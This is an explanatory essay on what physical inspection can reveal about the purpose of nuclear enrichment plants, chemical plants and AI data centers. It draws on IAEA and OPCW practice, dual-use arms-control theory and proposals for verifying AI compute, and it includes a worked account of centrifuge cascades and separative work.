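# What physical inspection reveals about the purpose of nuclear plants, chemical plants and data centers

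## What an inspector is asked to find out

In an on-site inspection, outside experts enter a facility to check that its owner is keeping to an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not turn civilian material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants under a convention that took effect in 1997. More recently, researchers have asked whether inspectors could do similar work in data centers, which house the computer chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence.

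Nuclear plants, chemical plants and data centers can all be used for permitted or prohibited purposes. Inspectors can often tell what a nuclear or chemical plant is used for from its equipment, materials and residues, although the purpose of some plants remains unclear. They find much less evidence of purpose at a data center.

### Three walks

An enrichment hall holds rows of gas centrifuges. These upright cylinders spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactor fuel and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. Pipes join the machines into cascades, in which each stage enriches the uranium a little further. An inspector can count the machines, compare the pipework with the drawings the state provided, and check the seals left on the last visit. A Georgia Tech account of inspectors' equipment also describes online monitors, which detect changes in the enrichment process, and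 swipes that collect dust from surfaces. A laboratory can tell from a particle smaller than a speck of dust whether someone has enriched uranium beyond the agreed level, though the analysis takes days or weeks. By then the inspector knows what the hall contains, roughly how much it could enrich, and a good deal about how far enrichment has gone, but cannot tell from anything in the hall why the state wants the uranium.

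The tour of a chemical plant often starts with a drive, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the "windshield" tour. BIS escorts OPCW teams at American plants. Its *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists features that might point to work with the most dangerous chemicals: armed guards, concertina wire, decontamination equipment, enclosed control rooms, blast protection, unusual metals in the process equipment, and a clinic ready to treat exposure. BIS adds that companies have legitimate reasons for such features and that many of them are routine or compulsory in the United States, so the tour alone establishes little. The inspector learns more from samples, the list of chemicals on site, and the stock records, in which opening stock plus production should equal transfers plus closing stock.

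An inspector in a server hall sees racks, cables and cooling equipment. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, outlines an inventory that the operator could submit, covering chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling. With that inventory, an inspector could count the accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that do the parallel arithmetic AI needs), see how cables connect them, and estimate how much computing the hall could do in a month. But the racks look the same whether the chips are training a frontier model, answering the public's questions or simulating the weather, and the operator can switch them between jobs by software. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no obvious analogue in AI to the environmental samples, such as swipes of dust, that nuclear inspectors take.

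### Four questions in one word

Someone who asks about the "purpose" of a facility may be asking any of four things, and the answers can come apart.

| Question | Enrichment hall | Chemical plant | Server hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is present? | Centrifuges; uranium and its enrichment | Chemicals, vessels, pipework | Accelerators and the network between them |
| What could it do? (capacity) | Uranium it could enrich in a year, and how far | Tonnes of a given chemical it could make in a year | Arithmetic it could perform in a month |
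| What is it doing, or what did it do? (use) | Making reactor fuel, or enriching further | Making the declared product, or something else | Training a model, running one, or other computing |
| Why? (intent) | Electricity, a weapon, or the option of one | Sales, defense research, or a weapon | A medical product, a cyberweapon, or both |

A plant that can make weapon-usable uranium may never have made any. A state that enriches uranium only to fuel grade may want electricity, or it may want the skill and the machines for later. An inspector can therefore be certain how a plant has been used and still not know what the state intends.

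Treaties normally have inspectors establish what is present at a facility and how it is used. Capacity matters mostly for deciding where to look harder. The clearest example is the part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* that covers plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals, the middle category. Inspectors must verify that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical is present, that production and consumption match the declared levels, and that nobody has diverted the chemicals to prohibited activities. They consider capacity when they assess the site's risk to decide how often and how intensively to inspect it afterwards. One criterion is how readily the site could convert to making, storing and filling toxic chemicals.

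The treaties do refer to intent, but they tie it to physical evidence. Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can check types and quantities by identifying the contents of a drum and weighing it.

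The standard nuclear safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to detect diversion of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". In *The Present Status of IAEA Safeguards on Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (1980), the IAEA concluded that it therefore need not determine what anyone does with the diverted material. It has to show that material is missing from where it should be. Carlson, in *IAEA safeguards* (2022), explains that the drafters wanted this because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb in a state that has promised not to build one, so a rule that demanded proof of a weapon would be close to useless.

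On Carlson's reading of the phrase, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the member states that rule on compliance, needs enough evidence to find diversion more likely than not, and must first look seriously into any reasonable explanation the state offers. The Board may also report a state when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. By June 2022 it had reported six states for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In effect, inspectors report what is present and how it is used, and the Board, a political body, decides what that implies about intent.

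### What nuclear and chemical inspectors check

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share, typically to between 3 and 5 percent for power reactors and to around 90 percent for weapons. Baker notes that centrifuges used to make reactor fuel can be rearranged to enrich uranium for weapons. A reactor sustains a controlled chain reaction for power, research or the production of isotopes. It also creates plutonium in its fuel, which a state must separate chemically before using it in a weapon. A scheduled chemical is one on the three lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents such as sarin and their closest precursors, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large volumes.

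In both fields, inspection starts from a declaration in which the state or operator says what a facility contains and does. Article 3 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the IAEA summarizes it, obliges every non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The state provides design information and accounts of its nuclear material. The method, as the IAEA described it in 1980, resembles an audit. The agency and the state divide a plant into areas where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors take their own measurements, compare the recorded stock with what is physically present, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. In plants that handle loose material, some difference nearly always remains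 because measurements have errors, so a discrepancy is a reason to investigate but not yet proof of theft. The agency aimed for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The OPCW asks for more detail about what happens to the product. For a Schedule 2 plant above a set threshold, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the state to declare each chemical, the plant's capacity to produce it, last year's quantities, next year's expected quantities, whether the plant is dedicated or multi-purpose, and where the output goes. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and stay no longer than 96 hours unless both sides agree to an extension. They check the declaration against what they find at the site. According to the OPCW's *Schedule 2 PIB Guidelines*, which prepare companies for the opening briefing, inspectors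 commonly ask for batch records, to see whether the record-keeping is consistent, and for a complete list of the chemicals on site.

Even a false declaration helps inspectors, because it commits the state to a detailed lie that one visit may expose. Sites that the state never declares are the harder problem. Baker counts Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria among the states that pursued nuclear weapons through secret facilities while under ordinary safeguards, and part of Iraq's program ran in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. After 1991 many states accepted Additional Protocols, which give the IAEA wider access and more information, but a clean result at a declared plant still covers only that plant.

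### Clusters, training and inference

An AI cluster is a set of accelerators, often thousands, on a network fast enough for them to work on one job, called the cluster's workload. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, the cluster runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little after each batch, for weeks or months in the largest runs. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. During inference, which follows training, the weights stay fixed while the model answers a question or carries out a task. Training and inference consist mostly of the same kinds of arithmetic, and an operator can use the same accelerators for either.

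Proposed rules on AI often target large training runs because these create the most capable models and need chips, which outsiders can count. Baker argues that chips are easier to track than algorithms and data, the other ingredients of AI progress, and that the supply chain for high-end chips is highly concentrated. One of his example rules would require advance approval from an independent safety auditor for any training run above a compute threshold. Another would stop a run once the model's offensive cyber skills reached a set level on an agreed benchmark. Inspectors could in principle enforce the first rule by finding out how much training a cluster had done. Enforcing the second would require someone to test the model, because counting chips does not show what a model can do. Baker also notes that a compute threshold would become outdated, since better algorithms let developers reach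 the same capability with less computing.

### Two opening positions

Researchers disagree about how far experience from nuclear and chemical inspections applies to AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, grew out of a research sprint held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. It argues that dual use is "structurally harder" in AI because sarin has no civilian use, whereas one GPU cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector therefore has to determine whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present.

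Sarin is about the easiest case in chemistry for inferring a prohibited purpose from presence alone. Even so, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state run a single small-scale facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, for permitted purposes that include medical research and protection against chemical weapons. A GPU cluster is more like a multi-purpose Schedule 2 plant or an enrichment hall, where presence has never been enough to establish purpose. Inspectors also need to know how a facility is used, and much of the practical difficulty lies in finding that out. How easily an observer can tell permitted from prohibited uses (distinguishability) is a separate matter from how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy (integration).

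In the Uppsala article, Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. Their practical proposal for AI, which does not depend on the sarin example, is to rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power-grid data, chip exports, cloud traffic and voluntary telemetry (measurements that the hardware reports while it runs). Inspectors would visit top-tier facilities routinely and other sites in response to an anomaly or a state's request.

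Baker is more hopeful, within limits. He claims that "with certain preparations" the foreseeable challenges would be "reduced to levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control". This claim covers only AI development that needs very large numbers of specialized chips. The two preparations are to develop private, secure and affordable methods for verifying what the hardware has done, given access to it, and to build a first, incomplete inspection system that states can strengthen later. He calls these tall orders. He wrote the study mainly as an independent contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, and its views are his own.

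The two positions conflict less than they first seem to. Baker concedes that nuclear inspectors never had to verify the use of information technology and that their experience offers no obvious model for it. He proposes that the chips record their own activity, for example in a log that shows any tampering. A visiting inspector would then mainly have to confirm that the declared chips are there and that their recording mechanisms are intact, which is easier than finding out directly how the chips were used. If nobody can build such a mechanism, or an operator can defeat it, inspectors would still need another way to establish use. To check compliance with rules about dangerous capabilities, someone would also have to evaluate the model.

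No international agreement now in force appears to give international inspectors a right to examine the computing in AI data centers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues treat an AI treaty as hypothetical and leave open whether it is politically achievable. Krawec considers even a compulsory hardware inventory a distant prospect, because it would require a central verification body that could compel developers to report. Existing inspection rights cover nuclear material and chemicals. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can take place almost anywhere in a member state, so inspectors could in principle enter a data center, but only to look for chemical weapons. Access for any other purpose depends on the operator's consent or the law of the country where the data center is located.

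## How easily permitted and prohibited uses can be told apart

Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so the label "dual use" does not help much in predicting which technologies states will agree to limit. States have signed agreements on long-range missiles, warships and nuclear material, but failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons after years of talks. In *Dual Use Deception* (*International Organization*, 2023), Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by scoring each technology on distinguishability and integration. Inspectors must look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. They may also learn a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement if a technology is highly integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

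An agreement needs enough openness for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that it exposes either side's weak points. Vaynman had earlier written about this trade-off with Andrew Coe. Distinguishability adapts an older question in international relations, whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. When they cannot, a state that arms to protect itself alarms its neighbors. A civilian nuclear program can also alarm neighbors if they cannot tell it from a military one.

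### What goes into the two scores

Four attributes affect how easily permitted and prohibited uses of a technology can be told apart, and one is the technology's physical properties. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a merchant ship lacks, but sarin and the industrial compound ethylene glycol are both clear, colorless, odorless liquids, so inspectors have to take a sample to tell them apart.

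Another attribute is the development pathway, meaning the equipment and steps that lead to the finished product. Early missiles and space rockets shared almost all of their development pathway. The Soviet R-7 missile entered service in August 1957, and a modified R-7 put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit that October.

Differences in deployment can distinguish uses that share a technology. By the late 1960s the superpowers were moving their long-range missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets still took off from well-known sites above ground. The speed of converting a technology from one use to another also matters. In the First World War, armies mounted very large guns on railcars, but an ordinary railcar could not absorb the recoil, so building a special one was faster than converting an ordinary one. Vaynman and Volpe judge that many civilian chemical plants,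 by contrast, could quickly switch to making chemical warfare agents.

Integration has two attributes, pervasiveness and marginal cost. Explosives are pervasive because miners, demolition crews, armies and airbag makers all use them. Nuclear technology is less pervasive. It produces electricity, explosives and radioisotopes, and that list has not grown in seventy years. Marginal cost is the cost of making and fielding one more unit. Commercial competition made small drones cheap, which encouraged companies and armies to find new uses for them. Reactors have stayed expensive, and Westinghouse declared bankruptcy in 2017 after several of its projects ran over budget.

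Drones also show why integration matters to an inspected state. If states agreed to limit armed drones, inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to check that none were building armed ones. They might also see power systems that a competitor would like to copy, and learn how many military drones the country could build in a war and which factories to bomb. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear plant learns about the nuclear program but very little about the rest of the country's forces.

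### Four combinations

Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era, from firearms to cyber weapons, and checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements signed between 1816 and 2010. They wrote case studies and used a common codebook to score each technology high or low. If a technology changed enough to alter its score, they split its case into separate periods. This produced 29 episodes in four groups.

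| | Niche technology | Ubiquitous technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970; satellites before 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery, explosives. Agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology; long-range rockets before 1970. Some agreements, with a narrow scope, intrusive inspections or both | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953. Almost no agreements |

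In the bottom right-hand group, called the "dead zone", states would need intrusive inspections to detect cheating but cannot accept them because inspectors would see too much else.

The most informative cases are those in which permitted and prohibited uses became easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites because it could not tell the two kinds of rocket apart. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the rockets looked different and stood in different places, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the superpowers agreed on limits. Better spy satellites helped, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the improved ability to distinguish the rockets to the rockets themselves.

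Peaceful spacecraft can be hard to distinguish from anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much. The satellite talks are probably the best evidence in the study, because the same two governments signed missile agreements in 1979 and 1987, so hostility between them cannot be the whole reason the satellite talks failed.

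### Why nuclear inspection works on this account

A nuclear plant that produces material for bombs can look like one that produces fuel. Vaynman and Volpe put nuclear technology in the bottom row and score it low on all four attributes. Civil and military programs use the same methods to enrich uranium and to separate plutonium from used fuel. The programs need not differ until a state turns the material into a weapon, which it can do quickly if it has enough in stock. American intelligence analysts had reached much the same view by 1963, when they called the early stages of a plutonium weapons program "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

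On this account, states accept nuclear inspection because they can let inspectors see a great deal without serious harm. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no fears for the country's security outside the nuclear program. Inspection also benefited West Germany, because Moscow had less reason to attack if it could confirm that the country was not building a bomb.

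A low score for distinguishability means that outsiders need inspectors, who can still succeed. An American official explained in 1967 that governments could often locate a nuclear facility by their own means, but could not usually find out what went on inside it. Two years earlier Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, had described how inspectors might monitor a centrifuge plant without relying on what the buildings looked like. They would need continuous access to the perimeter of the process buildings, and they would measure the electricity and uranium going in and the enriched product and waste coming out.

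Nuclear inspection requires measurements that can show what a plant is used for and governments willing to allow them. Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains that willingness, but it mostly assumes that inspectors with enough access can work out what a plant is doing. It is uncertain whether they could do so at a data center.

### The same scores with different results

Chemical technology also scores low on distinguishability. Its military integration is low because armies confine chemical weapons to specialized units, but its civilian integration is high because the chemical industry supplies nearly every part of the economy. The military score suggests that states could tolerate inspections, but the civilian score suggests that they could not.

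Western governments insisted on mandatory on-site inspection during the negotiations that led to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union accepted it in 1987. Chemical companies and military planners still had secrets to protect, so the negotiators let inspected sites lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. Companies could tolerate inspection because many were already used to government inspectors, and their industry was mature enough that a visitor would learn little of use to a competitor.

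Biotechnology since 1953 has the same scores, yet the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system, and later attempts to add one failed. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to biotechnology companies, which had new discoveries to guard and opposed inspection much harder. This explanation fits the later failures better than the original omission, because by their own chronology commercial interest in genetic engineering grew only after 1973. For 1972, they also cite Soviet resistance to inspection and an American belief that the Soviet Union, which went on to cheat on a large scale, would gain little by cheating.

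They had to go beyond the scores to explain why the two conventions differ, and they already knew how each case had turned out. Still, the comparison suggests looking at how much valuable information a competitor could get from a visit in other industries. AI developers work in a fast-moving field and have a lot to protect, so in this respect they are more like biotechnology companies than like the chemical companies of the 1980s.

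### What the theory implies for AI

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe make predictions about it in their conclusion. They expect military AI systems to be indistinguishable from civilian ones, with any sign of the end use hidden in opaque source code. Verification would then require access to the systems' inner workings. They also expect AI to spread so widely through armies and economies that states will refuse such access, for fear of exposing other weapons and products. This would put AI in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate behavior, whose effects others can observe, than to limit capabilities. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done.

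A modern model's behavior depends mainly on its weights rather than its source code, and nobody can simply read off from the weights what the model is for. If anything, this makes permitted and prohibited uses harder to tell apart. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, also argues that the broad abilities of foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, make it easier to convert a civilian model to military use.

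The study offers less direct evidence about the machines in a data center. An online appendix gives quick scores to some technologies that the study left out because they are not weapons. It rates both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the same combination as the dead zone. But the study warns against treating the absence of agreements on such technologies as support for its theory. States have had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of a treaty on computers is only weak evidence that inspectors could never verify one.

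The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states could count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says states are competing over the inputs to it. It lists compute and chip factories among those inputs, so its objection is weaker against a rule that counts them.

An agreement need not draw its line between military and civilian use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production, so states did not have to inspect factories. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits weapons and allows enrichment under inspection. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, said that a more comprehensive definition of the prohibited activities was not possible. A compute threshold for training runs, such as the one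 in Baker's example, would similarly apply whether a hospital or an army had ordered the run. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from other computing, but not military AI from civilian AI.

How easily inspectors can tell permitted uses from prohibited ones also depends on how people build and operate the equipment. A factory that makes parts with 3D printers has fewer molds and special tools for an inspector to recognize, but the printers could keep a record of every part they make. Baker similarly proposes chips that log their own activity.

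### Objections to the theory

Scoring distinguishability as only "high" or "low" hides considerable differences between technologies. Nuclear technology and biotechnology both score low, but nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a batch of uranium is, whereas a scientist who studies a pathogen to prevent a pandemic may use the same methods as one who wants a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe recognize such differences in their case studies, where they describe biotechnology as one of the hardest technologies to distinguish.

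The paper's method partly answers the objection. Under the codebook, researchers assess the four attributes separately, decide which matter most, and note any that cut against the overall score. They can also score military and civilian integration separately. According to the paper, using two scales is already an improvement, because earlier scholars treated dual use as a single yes-or-no property. These details help a reader of the case studies, but the table with four groups still treats permitted and prohibited uses as equally hard to tell apart at a uranium plant and a pathogen laboratory. The individual attributes are more useful than the overall score for understanding what an inspector can find out.

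Another objection is that politics decides whether states accept inspection. *Dual Use Deception* states that technology does not determine the outcome and that it examines technology's effect with all else equal. It suggests that the balance of power or domestic politics may matter a lot when a technology poses few obstacles, and much less when the obstacles are severe. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because political factors can explain a case that doesn't fit.

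The Biological Weapons Convention is such a case, because states signed it for a technology in the dead zone. A commentary in War on the Rocks, which describes the theory as helpful, notes that later talks on verification failed partly because of ordinary political disputes, including those over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls. High integration would predict the dispute over confidentiality, and perhaps the one over biodefense, but the dispute over export controls is harder to explain this way.

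States can also become more or less willing to accept inspection while the technology stays the same. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker judged in 2023 that states would probably tolerate less burden from verification for AI than they had for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority. He thought the difference might shrink as the risks became more pressing. If he is right, the dead zone depends on how much inspection states will tolerate at a given level of fear.

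### The popular contrast as an argument

The popular contrast between nuclear or chemical plants and data centers usually leaves out what states will tolerate. It concerns what a visitor could find out once inside, and it amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The prohibited use needs different equipment or material from the permitted use.
2. Changing from one use to the other takes long enough for someone to notice.
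3. The prohibited use leaves traces that the operator cannot easily remove.
4. Therefore, a visit reveals how the operator uses the facility.

The premise about equipment and material corresponds to physical properties and the development pathway in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, and the premise about time corresponds to speed of conversion. The scheme has no separate category for traces because it is mainly about recognizing a military program while it is under way. Traces matter much more to an inspector who arrives after the operator has stopped.

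If the prohibited use needs different equipment, an inspector can recognize it during a visit. If changing over is also slow, the finding holds for some time before and after the visit, so occasional visits may be enough. Physical traces can reveal even earlier activity. Inspection can work without all three conditions. Where the same machines serve both purposes, for example, inspectors may still be able to identify the use from the material or residue. But if none of the conditions holds, an inspector could examine every machine in the building and not know what it was doing last week. This also assumes that inspectors can enter the right building and take samples there.

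After the First World War, Allied inspectors enforcing the Treaty of Versailles' limits on arms production had wide access to German factories but struggled to separate general machinery from machinery made especially for weapons. Germany had 7,000 factories, many of which could produce both military and commercial goods. Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster, who found that many machines could serve either purpose and that the firm Rhein-Metall was able to produce artillery under cover of railway work. The Allies left much of the machinery in place because Germany argued that it needed its industry to pay reparations. Factories could go back to making weapons after the inspectors left, so the inspectors had to keep returning without warning.

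Enrichment plants, reactors, chemical plants and data centers each test the three premises. The scores for nuclear and chemical technology already cast doubt on the premise about equipment, since permitted and prohibited uses share so much of it. When inspectors can still tell what a nuclear or chemical plant is doing, they must be relying largely on the material, the time a changeover takes, or the traces.

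## What inspectors can read in a uranium enrichment plant

The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, so inspectors learn more about a plant's purpose from the pipes that connect the centrifuges and the uranium inside than from the centrifuges themselves.

### How a cascade works

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a uranium compound that turns to gas when gently heated. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall, so the gas nearer the center becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. The richer gas (the product) leaves through one outlet and the poorer gas (the tails) through another.

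In a cascade, all the machines in a stage process gas of the same enrichment in parallel. They pass their product to the next stage and their tails to the previous one.

*Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008) reconstructed one such cascade from figures an Iranian official gave in a 2006 interview. It had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Natural uranium entered at the fifth stage, which had 24 machines, and the last stage probably had only one. Each hour 70 grams of gas went in and 7 grams came out at 3.5 percent uranium-235. On those figures, each of the eleven stages from the entry point up raised the share of uranium-235 by only about 15 percent of its previous value. The four stages below the entry point recovered some of the uranium-235 that would otherwise have gone to waste.

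Designers choose the number of stages to suit the enrichment they want. They make the cascade narrower towards the top because less gas remains there. Cascades for reactor fuel are therefore fairly short and wide, while those for high enrichment have more stages with fewer machines in each. An inspector who knows the type of centrifuge and the enrichment of the feed can estimate the enrichment of the product from the number of stages and the pipes between them.

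The piping layout gives only a rough estimate of how far a plant enriches uranium. In Glaser's simulations, the same 164-machine layout produced uranium enriched to anywhere from 3.5 to 5.7 percent, depending on how the operator set up and ran the machines. An inspector who has traced every pipe therefore still needs to measure the enrichment of the gas.

### Separative work

Engineers count the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). For a given batch of uranium, the formula is:

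SWU = P × V(N_P) + W × V(N_W) − F × V(N_F)

where V(N) = (2N − 1) × ln(N / (1 − N))

P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and each N is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream. V is the value function. Physicists chose its form so that the separative work a centrifuge can do in a year does not depend on the enrichment of the gas it receives.

Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.5 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium, which contains 0.711 percent, and leaves tails containing 0.3 percent. All the uranium-235 in the feed ends up in the product or the tails, so the plant needs 10.22 kilograms of feed and leaves 9.22 kilograms of tails. V is 2.78 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. The separative work is therefore 2.78 + (9.22 × 5.77) − (10.22 × 4.87), or about 6.2 SWU.

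Glaser estimates that an early Pakistani centrifuge, the type on which Iran based its first machines, does 2 to 3 SWU a year, so a single machine would need more than two years to do the work for that kilogram. He gives about 330 SWU a year for the AC100, a much larger American design. An inspector who counted machines without knowing their type could therefore misjudge a plant's capacity by a factor of more than 100.

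### Why capacity does not settle use

The IAEA measures the seriousness of a loss against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235), it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment. According to Glaser, producing each kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 165 SWU, so one significant quantity takes about 4,600 SWU.

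In the 2000s USEC, an American company, designed a commercial plant around the AC100 with a capacity of 3.8 million SWU a year. Producing one significant quantity would take about 0.12 percent of that. A single large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year. At 6.2 SWU per kilogram, producing that fuel takes 124,000 SWU, enough for about 27 significant quantities. Any plant big enough to fuel a power reactor is therefore big enough for a weapons program, so inspectors can't tell from its capacity how the owner uses it.

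Capacity is a little more informative about a plant's purpose when the plant is small. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year could produce a significant quantity annually but only about 4 percent of the reactor's fuel. Inspectors would want to know what such a plant was for, but its owner could say that it was a pilot plant or that it supplied a research reactor.

Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for weapons. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. A plant that lost none of the uranium-235 would have to remove about 844 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 4.5 percent uranium-235, and only another 148 to reach 90 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* estimates that starting from fuel-grade uranium would cut the time to bomb grade by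 more than 65 percent. Glaser finds that most of the separative work is already done at 3.5 percent. This is part of why Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to distinguish.

### What inspectors check and measure

An operator could misuse a declared plant by removing some of the declared uranium, enriching undeclared uranium, or enriching beyond the declared level. Inspectors use several methods because no single method detects all three.

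Inspectors begin with the plant's design. The IAEA guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* explains that states under the standard agreement must submit preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build or modify a plant. Inspectors then compare the hall with the drawings. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) reports that on 21 February 2023 inspectors confirmed that 50 cascades at Iran's main plant in Natanz were taking in natural uranium to produce uranium enriched to up to 5 percent. They also recorded which of four centrifuge models each cascade contained and how far Iran had got with installing more cascades.

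An undeclared connection between two cascades, or an extra point for feeding in gas or drawing it off, may mean that the operator is making a different product. The pipes show only what the cascades could produce in their present arrangement, so inspectors need to examine the uranium to find out what the cascades have produced.

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so inspectors can measure it with a detector outside a pipe or cylinder. For gas in a pipe, they also need the pressure, because thin gas at high enrichment can give the same reading as denser gas at low enrichment. A laboratory can get a more precise result from a small sample. The IAEA calls this destructive analysis because it uses up the sample. Continuous monitors take readings between visits, and one did so at Natanz until June 2022, when the agency removed it at Iran's request.

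Inspectors also weigh the cylinders and compare the uranium-235 in the feed with the total in the product and tails. In the worked example, 10.22 kilograms of natural uranium contained 72.7 grams of uranium-235, of which 45 grams went into the product and 27.7 grams into the tails. If inspectors found much less than 27.7 grams in the tails, the missing uranium-235 might have gone into product that the operator had not declared.

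Real accounts are less exact because operators can only estimate their output until they take the product out. Iran estimated that its pilot plant at Natanz made 16.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 60 percent over three months in early 2023. The IAEA (2023) reported in May that inspectors had verified 17.8 kilograms. A difference like this is not suspicious in itself.

Even a perfect material balance would miss undeclared uranium if the operator fed it in and removed all the enriched and depleted uranium it produced, because the declared stocks would still add up. Inspectors might find evidence of this in the pipes or in dust.

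Inspectors swipe dust from surfaces in the plant. The dust can contain uranium because small amounts of uranium hexafluoride gas escape when workers connect and disconnect equipment. The gas reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny solid particles. A laboratory picks out single uranium particles and measures the isotopes in each. If it analyzed all the dust together, it could miss a few highly enriched particles among thousands of ordinary ones.

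Each particle keeps the enrichment that the gas had when it escaped, so a swipe can reveal something the plant did before the inspectors arrived. The swipe cannot show how much uranium reached that enrichment, and a particle's enrichment does not indicate when the particle formed. Workers may also have brought the particle in on second-hand equipment. A particle with an unexpected enrichment therefore gives inspectors good reason to question the operator, but they need other evidence to interpret it.

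None of this helps with a secret plant, which may also be hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a centrifuge plant may use as little as a tenth of the power of an older gas diffusion plant and would be hard to distinguish from other light industry.

### Seeing the cascades without learning centrifuge secrets

Governments and companies with centrifuge technology do not want visitors to learn how to build the machines, for both commercial and security reasons. The technology has already spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, explains that for more than a decade, disputes, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach to inspecting these plants.

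Six holders of the technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980, together with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States over whether safeguards should address undeclared material and activities. The answer affects how much access inspectors need. They can do much of the work of accounting for declared uranium by measuring what enters and leaves the process building, as Seaborg had proposed in 1965, but they have to see the cascades to look for undeclared enrichment.

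Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that after two and a half years the project chose limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may enter the cascade area without advance warning, but only a limited number of times. The participants agreed on this measure but still disagreed about what safeguards were for.

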